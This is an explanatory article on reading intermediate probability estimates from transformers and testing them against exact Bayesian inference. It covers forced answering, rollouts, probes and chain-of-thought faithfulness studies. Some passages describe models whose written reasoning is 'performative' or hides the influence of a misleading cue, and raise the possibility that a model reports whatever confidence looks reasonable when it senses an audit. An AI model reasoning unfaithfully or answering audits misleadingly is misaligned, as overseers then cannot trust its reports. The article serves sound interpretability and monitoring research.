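# Reading intermediate probability estimates from transformers and testing them against exact inference

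## What is being read, and what would the exact answer be?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It takes in a sequence of symbols, usually text, and outputs a probability for every symbol that could come next. Researchers also try to get other probabilities out of it, such as the probability of each possible answer to a question partway through the model's working, or the probability that each of several hidden causes produced the data so far. An *intermediate estimate* is a probability distribution of this kind, taken from the network before its final answer, and a *readout* is any procedure for getting one.

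Nobody can check an intermediate estimate on ordinary text, because nobody knows the right probabilities. Experimenters therefore write their own set of rules for producing the data, called a *generating process*. They can then calculate the right probabilities from the rules and compare the estimates with them.

### From text to next-token probabilities

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A table maps each token to a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the network also encodes the token's position in the text. From then on each position has its own vector, and a stack of *layers* modifies those vectors one layer at a time.

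A layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions. For each position, it compares that position's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of that position and every earlier one, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the corresponding "value" vectors. Several of these operations, called attention heads, run in parallel. The *feed-forward network* then transforms the vector at each position separately.

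Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, then, as in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*. It is the only channel that carries information across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. So if layer 7 uses something that layer 3 computed about a hidden variable, that information must be in the residual stream between them, though it may be hard to decode.

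After the last layer, the network rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score, or *logit*. The softmax function turns the scores $s_i$ into next-token probabilities $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$.

Some experiments use transformers whose attention also covers later positions and which fill in a missing symbol. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues trained such transformers in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (2024). The residual stream works the same way in them.

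### A chain of three variables

A *latent variable* is a variable in the generating process that the transformer never receives directly. The *joint distribution* gives a probability to every combination of the variables' values. Summing it over every variable except one gives that variable's *marginal*. The *posterior* of a variable is its distribution given everything observed so far, and *exact inference* means computing posteriors and marginals from the generating process without approximation.

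Take three yes/no variables in a chain, A → B → C, where 1 means yes. A is 1 with probability 0.2. B is 1 with probability 0.9 if A is 1, and 0.1 if A is 0. C is 1 with probability 0.8 if B is 1, and 0.3 if B is 0. C depends on A only through B. Multiplying along the chain gives the whole joint distribution:

| A | B | C | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.504 |
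| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.216 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.016 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.144 |

Now suppose someone observes C = 1. Four rows survive, with total probability 0.216 + 0.064 + 0.006 + 0.144 = 0.430. The surviving rows with B = 1 add up to 0.208, and those with A = 1 add up to 0.150. Hence

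$$P(B{=}1 \mid C{=}1) = \frac{0.208}{0.430} = 0.484, \qquad P(A{=}1 \mid C{=}1) = \frac{0.150}{0.430} = 0.349.$$

Before the observation, the probability of B was 0.26 and the probability of A was 0.2. Observing C = 1 multiplies the odds on B by 0.8/0.3, about 2.67, but the odds on A by only 0.75/0.35, about 2.14. The evidence is weaker for A because C depends on A only through B.

This method, called enumeration, quickly becomes impractical because a table for *n* yes/no variables has $2^n$ rows, or about $10^{30}$ for a hundred variables. For a chain, we can get the answer without building the full table. Summing over A gives P(B=1) = 0.26 and P(B=0) = 0.74, and then summing over B gives P(C=1) = 0.43. In a University of Toronto lecture, Zemel and Urtasun (2016) say that for *n* variables with *k* values each, the table takes on the order of $k^n$ operations and the step-by-step sums take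 on the order of $nk^2$. For a hundred yes/no variables, $nk^2$ is 400.

Belief propagation computes the same sums by passing messages between neighbouring variables. It is exact when the graph of variables is a tree but only approximate when the graph has loops (Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss, 2004). No known method is fast on every graph. *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) cites Cooper's 1990 result that exact inference is NP-hard and Dagum and Luby's 1993 result that approximate inference is NP-hard too. An algorithm that solved an NP-hard problem quickly in all cases would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The difficulty of inference depends heavily on how densely the variables connect.

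The data in these experiments look so artificial because researchers need to be able to compute the exact answer. Garnier-Brun and colleagues generate each sequence from a fixed tree because the work of computing exact marginals on it grows only linearly with the tree's size.

### Two senses of "intermediate"

An estimate can be intermediate because the model has processed only part of the text or because it has run only some of its layers. Both cases fit on a grid, with text positions running across and layers running up.

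*Part-way through the text* means stopping at some position and running all the network's layers there. *Part-way through the layers* means keeping the text fixed and looking at the residual stream after, say, layer 5 of 12. One simple way to get a distribution over tokens from that layer is to feed its vector directly into the output step that normally follows the last layer, as *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) describes.

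One study can use both. The LessWrong post *measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought* concerns models that write out their reasoning before answering multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Its author cut the written reasoning after each sentence, appended "The answer is" and recorded the probabilities of the options. Separately, the author trained small linear models, or *probes*, to predict the final answer from the residual stream of a middle layer.

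Exact inference gives a correct value for each position in the text, but not for each layer. Suppose a text reveals C = 1 and then A = 1. The correct probability that B = 1 starts at 0.26, rises to 0.484 after the first observation, and reaches 0.144/0.150 = 0.96 after the second. Once the network has both observations as input, the posterior is 0.96, and probability theory doesn't determine what layer 5 should hold. A reading of 0.484 there might be a half-finished calculation, or it might mean nothing. To call it a correct intermediate step, one has to name an algorithm that computes the posterior in stages and specify which stage layer 5 corresponds to.

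### How far apart are two distributions?

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a single distribution is. In bits,

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In the chain, the entropy of A rises from 0.722 bits before any observation to 0.933 bits after observing C = 1. A becomes less certain because the evidence favours the value that was less likely, which moves the probability towards one half.

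*KL divergence* compares two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions *p* and *q* is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. With the posterior of A as *p* and its prior as *q*, it is 0.087 bits, which can be read as the information gained about A from observing C = 1. Swapping the two gives 0.077 bits, and papers differ in which order they use.

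*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, $\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. The distance between A's distributions before and after the observation is 0.349 − 0.2 = 0.149.

Two different distributions can have the same entropy. If a model gives A = 1 a probability of 0.8 when the true probability is 0.2, its entropy is exactly right, at 0.722 bits, but the KL divergence is 1.2 bits and the total variation distance is 0.6. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses the difference in entropy as its main score, but acknowledges this problem and reports the other two measures as a check.

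For a task in which a hidden state changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step, Agarwal and colleagues report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats (one bit is 0.693 nats) and an average total variation distance of 0.018. Under the usual definitions, these cannot both be averages over the same predictions. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$ when the divergence is in nats, so an average divergence of 0.00011 allows an average total variation of at most 0.0074. Either figure alone would still indicate a close match.

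### Why training should lead to the right probabilities

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the *cross-entropy*: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Write *c* for the context, *y* for the next token, *z* for the latent variables, *p* for the true probabilities under the generating process and *q* for the network's. The expected loss is

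$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y\mid c)\right].$$

The predictor that minimises it is the *Bayesian posterior predictive*,

$$p(y\mid c) = \sum_z p(y\mid z,c)\,p(z\mid c),$$

that is, the prediction under each possible value of the latent variables, weighted by the posterior probability of that value.

The proof is short. For a fixed context,

$$-\sum_y p\log q \;=\; -\sum_y p\log p \;+\; \sum_y p\log\frac{p}{q} \;=\; H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

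Averaging over contexts gives

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_c\left[H(p(\cdot\mid c))\right] + \mathbb{E}_c\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the same for every predictor. The second is never negative, because $\log x \le x-1$ implies $\sum p\log(q/p) \le \sum p\,(q/p-1) \le 0$, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, used this result to train transformers as general-purpose approximators of Bayesian prediction.

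Suppose the chain's training sequences show A and then C, but never B. The ideal network outputs 0.75 for C = 1 after A = 1, and 0.35 after A = 0. Its average loss is 0.910 bits. A network that ignored A and always output 0.43 would average 0.986 bits, and the difference of 0.076 bits equals its average KL divergence from the correct probabilities.

A network with the lowest possible loss gives the right output probabilities for contexts that the generating process produces. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for contexts that never occur in training, such as a prompt with an odd phrase appended.

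The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a real network will reach the best function. Agarwal and colleagues note that their own version defines this function without showing that any architecture can represent or learn it. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) split the shortfall into three parts: even the best weights for the architecture may miss the target, the training data are finite, and the optimiser may stop short of the best weights for those data. They found the overall match very good, but separately trained copies of a network still disagreed when the networks were larger, especially on cases that were rare in training.

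Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, show how large the shortfall can be. In one of their tasks, each token label stands for a pair of coordinates, each coordinate follows its own random chain, and the assignment of labels to pairs is hidden and changes with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor had an extra loss of 0.038 bits per token relative to a predictor that knows all the parameters of the sequence. Two-layer transformers had extra losses of 0.143 and 0.134, slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs (0.124). Eight-layer transformers, which also got more training, reached 0.040. The theorem holds equally for all of these networks, so relying on it alone would have led to a badly wrong conclusion about the small ones.

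The latent posterior $p(z\mid c)$ appears in the formula for the ideal prediction but need not appear anywhere in the network. Müller and colleagues present it as an advantage that their networks learn the prediction directly, "without ever instantiating the posterior". Feder and Urbanke caution about their own results that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation".

In the chain, for example, a lookup table with two entries, 0.75 and 0.35, achieves the lowest possible loss on sequences of A followed by C, although it has no entry for B. The probability of C = 1 is always 0.3 plus half the probability of B = 1. An experimenter who knows this can calculate the correct probability of B = 1, which is 0.9, from the table's output of 0.75, but the experimenter is then doing the inference about B, not the table.

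## How does extending the prompt reveal an intermediate estimate?

*Prompt extension* is a way to get a language model's estimate of a variable other than the next token by adding words to the text until the next token has to be about that variable. For instance, if a model is working on a multiple-choice question, adding "The answer is" will usually make it put much of its probability on the letters of the options.

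*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method under the name "early answering". It was used to test whether the reasoning a model writes before answering, its *chain of thought*, affects the answer. Later papers also call the method "forced answering".

### The procedure

1. Let the model write its whole chain of thought, and split it into sentences or paragraphs.
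2. Keep the question and the first *i* sentences, and delete the rest.
3. Append a suffix such as "The answer is".
4. Run the network and record the probability of each candidate answer as the next token.
5. Divide these probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one.
6. Repeat for every *i*, starting from zero.

With one sentence of reasoning kept, a prompt might look like this:

```
Question: Start with 12. Add 8, multiply the result by 3,
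then subtract 15.
Options: A) 45, B) 51, C) 21
Reasoning: 12 + 8 = 20.
The answer is
```

Suppose the network gives A a probability of 0.24, B 0.20 and C 0.16. The remaining 0.40 goes to other tokens, such as "the" or a digit. Dividing by 0.60 gives an intermediate estimate of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. In general, if *x* is the question, $r_1,\dots,r_i$ are the sentences kept, *s* is the suffix and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidate answers, the estimate is

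$$\hat p_i(a) = \frac{q(a \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_i, s)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} q(a' \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_i, s)},$$

where *q* is the network's next-token probability.

Dividing by the sum discards the total probability on the candidates. If the three letters had received 0.0024, 0.0020 and 0.0016, the estimate would be the same, even though the network would be assigning a probability of only 0.006 to any of them coming next. The total is therefore worth reporting too, and a good suffix makes it large. Lanham and colleagues asked "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?" and then started the model's reply for it, up to an opening bracket, so that a letter was the natural next token.

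In this example, exact inference would give A a probability of 1 at every cut, even the one before any reasoning, because the question alone determines the answer. The written sentences only reduce the arithmetic left for the network's layers, without adding evidence. A rising estimate here indicates progress in the computation, whereas in the chain A → B → C, observing C changes the correct probability of A.

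### Prompt extension and rollouts can disagree

Another way to get an estimate at the same cut is to let the model carry on writing, many times over, and count the answers it reaches. This is the *rollout estimate*. With *m* sampled continuations $R^{(1)},\dots,R^{(m)}$, it is

$$\hat\rho_i(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the answer in } R^{(j)} \text{ is } a\right], \qquad R^{(j)} \sim q(\cdot \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_i).$$

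This formula has no suffix, so the model continues its own text in its own way, which is the method's main advantage. However, the model has to write *m* complete continuations at every cut. With ten samples, an answer with a true share of one half has a standard error of 0.16, so small changes between cuts are weak evidence that the true share has changed.

In the arithmetic example, suppose the model gets the remaining steps right in 90% of its continuations. The rollout estimate for A would be about 0.9, while the prompted estimate was 0.40. Both estimates are valid, but they differ because the suffix requires the network to multiply and subtract in a single pass through its layers, which it may not be able to do. In a rollout, it first writes "20 × 3 = 60" and then works from the 60.

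The estimate read straight after the suffix can also be closer to the exact posterior than the rollout estimate. In the earlier chain A → B → C, the exact posterior probability that A = 1 given C = 1 is 0.349. A well-trained network that is told C = 1 and asked whether A = 1 might give "yes" a probability of 0.349 straight after the suffix. If it instead writes out the calculation and then states the more likely value, every rollout ends in "no" and the rollout estimate for "yes" is 0. Rollouts therefore measure how often the model gives an answer, which can be far from the probability that the answer is correct.

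For the two estimates to agree, the prompted probability now would have to equal the average of the prompted probabilities later, weighted by how likely each continuation is:

$$\hat p_i(a) = \sum_{R} q(R \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_i)\; \hat p(a \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_i, R),$$

and after a complete continuation, the prompted answer would have to match the one written in it. The condition on averages is known as the martingale property. *Martingale Score* uses it as a test of rational updating: if someone can predict which way their estimate will move, they should have moved it already. In the arithmetic example the left side is 0.40 and the right side is about 0.9. Training doesn't force the two sides to match, since "The answer is" rarely turns up halfway through a calculation in ordinary text.

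### Small models on arithmetic questions

Baram Sosis applied both readouts and linear probes to the same chains of thought in the LessWrong post *measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*. Sosis used five chat models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, released in early 2024, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. None had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, as later models are. The questions were short arithmetic problems with three options, so guessing would score 33.3%.

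| Parameters | Accuracy without a chain of thought | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6% | 45.8% |
| 1.8 billion | 34.9% | 79.3% |
| 4 billion | 42.0% | 88.2% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| 14 billion | 49.3% | 81.2% |

With a chain of thought, the two largest models did a little worse than the 4-billion-parameter model because they often output "none of the above" when their result matched no option, whereas smaller models guessed.

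For each question, Sosis had the model write a reference chain at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token. He then sampled ten new continuations from the end of each sentence at temperature 0.7. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. For example, if the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, sampling at temperature 0.7 picks the likelier one 77% of the time.

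When the reference chain was right, almost all the rollouts were right too, wherever they started, except with the smallest model. When it was wrong, rollouts from early sentences still often reached the correct answer, at least with the larger models, but rollouts from later sentences usually didn't. This would be expected if the chain contains an error and only the later rollouts continue from text that includes it.

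The estimates from prompt extension were barely better than at the start even 60–80% of the way through a correct chain. They became confident only at the end, when the text generally contained the final number and the network only had to match it to a letter. The linear probes stayed close to equal probabilities for most of the chain, then rose above 90% as the number appeared.

He also averaged the KL divergences over questions and sentences. Rollouts were close to the reference chain's eventual answer, and probes were close to uniform. Prompted estimates were in between, some way from uniform but still far from the eventual answer, so they often favoured an option that the chain did not end up choosing.

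This happened because the networks couldn't get from the partial text to the answer without writing the steps in between. Their answers were already mostly settled halfway through, since most rollouts from that point ended the same way.

On a set of common-sense questions, by contrast, where a chain of thought hardly improved accuracy, Sosis's models guessed the eventual answer from partial chains more consistently. Lanham and colleagues had seen the same variation between tasks in a much larger, 175-billion-parameter model. They collected 100 chains per question on eight multiple-choice tasks and cut each chain after every sentence. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions.

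An estimate can also change without becoming more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, truncating the chain of thought affected the answers more than on any other task except algebra, but the full chain raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

### How a preference for letters looked like a belief

Sosis's smallest model was strongly biased toward the letter C. Without a chain of thought, it chose C on 74% of questions, B on the rest, and never A. Larger models had a milder form of this bias, and randomising the order of the options in the questions and in the worked examples in the prompt did not eliminate it.

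Extending the prompt nearly produced a false discovery. Training a probe to predict the model's final answer is flawed because the model might favour one option early on and another later. Sosis instead trained probes to predict the answer the model gave when prompted at each cut. These probes had lower test error, sometimes by a lot. Their outputs fell into two separate groups early in the chain, and the groups merged abruptly partway through, as if the model had settled on an answer.

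The pattern arose because the models' preferred answer letter depended partly on how many sentences of reasoning the prompt contained, and the probes had learned to recognise the sentence number. For example, a probe that detects only that no reasoning has been written yet, and always predicts C, would match the smallest model's answers 74% of the time without using anything from the question. When Sosis resampled the training data to remove the letter preferences, the pattern largely disappeared.

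There is a cleaner way to remove such a preference from the prompted estimate itself. Suppose the network's score for an answer is $u_k + b_l$, where $u_k$ depends on what the answer says and $b_l$ on the letter in front of it. Ask the question three times, rotating the options so that each answer appears once under each letter. The average score for answer *k* is then

$$u_k + \frac{b_A + b_B + b_C}{3}.$$

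The second term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in the softmax. The cancellation is exact only if the letter preference adds to the score in this way and the average covers all three versions of each question. Sosis's shuffling wasn't enough because choosing one random order per question spreads the preference evenly over the answers but leaves it in each reading.

### What changes in reasoning models?

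Reasoning models are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, with ordinary chat models and with *distilled* models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. The tasks included common-sense questions, law school admission questions and graduate-level science. After each reasoning step, the researchers added an instruction to answer and tracked the probability of the option that the model finally chose.

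The answer before any reasoning differed from the final answer in 25% of cases for the chat models, 24% for the reasoning models and 65% for the distilled models. In the distilled models, the probability of the final answer often jumped only near the end of the reasoning, frequently at the last step.

These curves track the eventual winner, which is picked with hindsight, so they can rise even when the model updates perfectly rationally. Suppose a model gives each side of a fair coin a probability of 0.5 until the text reveals the result. Whichever side comes up, its curve climbs from 0.5 to 1. The rise shows that the estimate changed, but it doesn't violate the martingale property, which concerns an option fixed in advance.

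Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used larger models: the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, also from 2025. They compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer from part of its reasoning:

- **Forced answering.** Their suffix for DeepSeek-R1 was the marker that ends the model's reasoning, followed by the opening of an answer field in the JSON data format. They then took the softmax over the scores of the four letters.
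- **An attention probe.** This small trained model takes a weighted average of one layer's vectors over all the tokens so far, and predicts the answer from that.
- **A text monitor.** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial reasoning and named the answer it was heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up collection of exam questions that mostly test recall, forced answers and probes predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three started much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the slopes of the accuracy curves differed during the reasoning. A difference near zero means that the monitor improved at the same rate as the readout it was compared with.

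| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The researchers call the reasoning on easy questions "performative", meaning that the model goes on writing as if it were undecided when its answer is already available. In *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of them work, they say they don't mean deception. The summary also reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as a probe reached 95% confidence saved about 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy.

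The comparison with the monitor is somewhat unfair, though, because the monitor was told not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" when in doubt. A forced answer can use everything the model knows about history or law, which the monitor was not supposed to do, so some of the gap on easy questions must come from that rule. Forced answers that are already accurate also have little room to improve, so the difference in slopes will be large whenever the monitor starts low. The safer conclusion is that DeepSeek-R1, stopped at the start of an easy question, would usually give the same answer as it does after reasoning. This contrasts sharply with Sosis's small models on arithmetic, but it does not establish that the model had "decided" in any further sense.

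Boppana and colleagues also checked whether expressions of doubt in the text coincided with low probe confidence. In DeepSeek-R1's responses on MMLU-Redux, there were 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per step when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and 0.045 in the other responses. This suggests that the probe's confidence reflects something real about the response. However, a roughly twofold difference is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's estimate. The individual moments also did not reliably coincide with jumps in the estimate.

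In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) tracked a model's confidence as it worked through a logical problem. They cut the chain short and asked the model directly how confident it was in the final answer, to find out which parts of the chain causally influence the answer and which are there only to sound plausible. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a later post, objects that a model might recognise such a question as an audit and report whatever confidence looks reasonable. Reading the probabilities of answer letters is less conspicuous, but it also relies on the model's output, so it only partly avoids this problem.

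### Does the suffix measure what the model had already worked out?

Sosis himself raised the main objection to his method, which is that the suffix puts the model in a situation it wasn't in when it wrote the text. The estimate may therefore show what one can infer from the partial text rather than what the model was "thinking" as it wrote.

Extending the prompt can reveal an intermediate estimate partly because each position in a text-generating transformer attends only to itself and earlier positions. Appending a suffix therefore leaves the vectors at all earlier positions exactly as they were during generation, and the suffix tokens can draw on those vectors at every layer. The text determines these vectors, because the network keeps no other memory from one token to the next, so there is no separate hidden state that the suffix could miss.

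But the suffix tokens also pass through all the layers, which adds computation. Boppana and colleagues note that forcing an answer gives the network a few extra runs in which to combine information. Suppose the text stops at "20 × 3 = 60" and the suffix then elicits the letter for 45. The network may have subtracted 15 while processing the 60, or only when it reached "The answer is". The output is the same either way. So prompt extension can show that the network can easily reach an answer from its current state, but not whether it had already computed that answer.

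The suffix also carries information. People normally write "The answer is" when they have finished working something out. A network that has learned this will predict the answer that someone who had finished would give, even though the reasoning in the prompt stops halfway. The formula for $\hat p_i$ conditions on the suffix *s* as well as the question and the reasoning, so the ideal predictor would treat all three as evidence.

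Some results from the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 suggest that this is a practical problem. With the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers predicted the final answer less well in the second half of the reasoning than in the first. The text up to a later cut includes all the text up to an earlier one, so the information available about the final answer can't have shrunk, and the readout must have become worse at extracting it. Boppana and colleagues suspect that breaking off the reasoning leaves these models with text unlike anything they would write, and that they then pick an answer that merely fits the current step. The attention probes found information in these models that the forced answers missed, so Sosis's treatment of prompted estimates as a rough upper bound on the information a model could have about its coming answer can't hold in general.

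Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option, and selected the cases where the model switched to that option. If the cue alone had settled the answer, the prompted probability of the cued option should have been high before any reasoning. It was high in the reasoning models, but in two of the distilled models it started lower and climbed during the chain of thought, even where the chain never acknowledged using the cue. The cue may have worked by steering the text sentence by sentence, or it may have settled the answer at once and the early suffix failed to elicit that answer. The prompted estimates alone are compatible with both explanations.

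One way to limit these problems is to try more than one suffix. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* uses "VERDICT:" to test whether a model reasoning about a criminal case leans towards "innocent" or "guilty", and reports that models often change their leaning late on. Boppana and colleagues chose the suffixes that most often produced a letter immediately. That is a sensible test of format, but a suffix can reliably produce letters and still produce the wrong ones. Reporting how much the estimates vary between suffixes would be more informative. If one suffix gives an option a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.7 at the same cut, a later move from 0.5 to 0.6 is not worth interpreting.

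A baseline without any reasoning takes little compute and helps avoid misreading later estimates. Lanham and colleagues included one by truncating the chain of thought to nothing. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) treats the probabilities of a direct answer as the model's initial belief, and relates them to the reasoning the model writes and to how it uses that reasoning. If a model is biased toward the letter C, the baseline shows that a probability of 0.74 for C halfway through the reasoning may not be due to the reasoning before it.

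Replacing the reasoning with filler controls for the extra computation. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with strings of dots, accuracy did not improve on any task and fell slightly on some. In that model, the gains from a chain of thought therefore came from the content of the sentences and not just from having more positions for computation.

Comparing prompted estimates with activations should help most with the objection, since a probe adds no text, but only if the probe is good enough. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux responses, a linear probe that looked at one token at a time predicted the final answer with 31.85% accuracy, averaged over positions, while an attention probe reached 87.98%. The same attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, so it had not simply learned to answer the questions itself. Results from single-token probes are therefore weak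 evidence about whether the information is there. This applies to Sosis's near-uniform probes and to the linear probes in *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, which stayed near chance on Gemma-3 27B until the last 40 tokens of chains that averaged 260.

When a good probe and a forced answer agree, as they mostly did for DeepSeek-R1 on easy questions, the suffix is unlikely to have created the answer. If they disagree, either may be wrong. In disagreements early in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux, the forced answer matched the model's final answer more often than the probe did, while for GPT-OSS on the same questions the probe matched more often.

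## Do estimates read from the output match known posteriors?

A small transformer's output probabilities can closely match the exact ones for variables that often appeared together in its training data. For variables that never appeared together, they match much better if the model first writes down values for the variables in between. Pretrained language models match known posteriors less closely. Their estimates usually move in the right direction as evidence arrives, but often by the wrong amount.

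### Small transformers trained on Bayesian networks

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) ran the closest test. They trained transformers on samples from Bayesian networks and compared the models' conditional probabilities with the true ones. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, such as A → B → C, with a table giving each variable's probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

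Each of their networks had 100 yes/no variables and 100 randomly placed arrows. They drew the probabilities in the tables from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so that the variables influenced each other strongly. Out of 100 such networks, they kept the 10 in which certain pairs of variables with no direct arrow between them carried the most information about each other. They held out 25 of these pairs in each network, so the two variables in a held-out pair never appeared in the same training sample.

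This selection matters because if two distant variables hardly affect each other, a model can get the conditional probability nearly right by ignoring the evidence and giving the marginal probability.

A training sample was a short text that named a target variable and then listed some variables and their values in random order. The researchers chose the variables in three ways:

- **Local.** The sample covered a randomly chosen variable and its neighbours in the network, out to a random distance, with each variable dropped 20% of the time.
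- **Wrong neighbourhoods.** The sample covered a neighbourhood taken from a different network, so the variables that appeared together mostly had little influence on each other.
- **Fully observed.** The sample covered all 100 variables, apart from one member of each held-out pair.

They trained a separate 10-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters for each network and type of data. To estimate, say, the probability of X4 given X1 = 0, they used prompts like this one:

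```
target: X4
X1=0
X2=1
X3=0
X4=
```

In *direct prediction*, the prompt went straight from X1 to X4. In *scaffolded generation*, the researchers supplied the names of the variables in between, in order, and the model sampled their values. In *free generation*, the model sampled both names and values until it reached the target. As a control, the researchers had the model fill in the same number of irrelevant variables. They read the probability of the target's value at the end of each prompt, and averaged it over 10 samples wherever the model had generated intermediate values.

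This method combines the two readouts from the previous section. The model writes a continuation, as in a rollout, but the estimate comes from the next-token probability at the end instead of a count of final answers.

The next table shows the mean squared error of direct prediction for strongly related pairs that the researchers did not hold out, and whether intermediate variables improved the estimates for held-out pairs. They drew the neighbourhood sizes from two distributions, labelled "Geometric" and "Zipfian".

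| Training data | Direct error, pairs not held out | Did intermediate variables help with held-out pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Local, geometric | 0.004 | Yes |
| Local, Zipfian | 0.003 | Yes |
| Fully observed | 0.013 | Not substantially |
| Wrong neighbourhoods, geometric | 0.052 | No |
| Wrong neighbourhoods, Zipfian | 0.056 | No |

A mean squared error of 0.004 means the estimated probability is typically off by about 0.06, and one of 0.052 means it is off by about 0.23. So with local data, the network could directly and accurately estimate probabilities for variables it had seen together. For held-out pairs, scaffolded and free generation were both significantly more accurate than direct prediction, while generating irrelevant intermediate variables did not improve accuracy.

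Free generation did about as well as scaffolded generation. With local training data, the variables the model wrote down blocked every path of influence between the observed variable and the target 70% of the time, compared with 34% for training data with the wrong neighbourhoods. Although nobody had trained the model to pick useful steps, it had learned to list variables that occur together, and in local data those variables connect one end of a path to the other.

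Training on local data also took fewer tokens. Free generation converged after about 200 million tokens, while a model trained on all the variables needed about 650 million to reach the same accuracy when answering directly, even though its training data included the tested pairs.

### Why do the intermediate variables help?

Suppose the training texts show A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Training then moves the network's estimates of P(B | A) and P(C | B) towards the correct values, but does not correct its direct estimate of P(C | A).

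The missing probability follows from the two that the network has learned:

$$P(C{=}1 \mid A{=}1) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.75.$$

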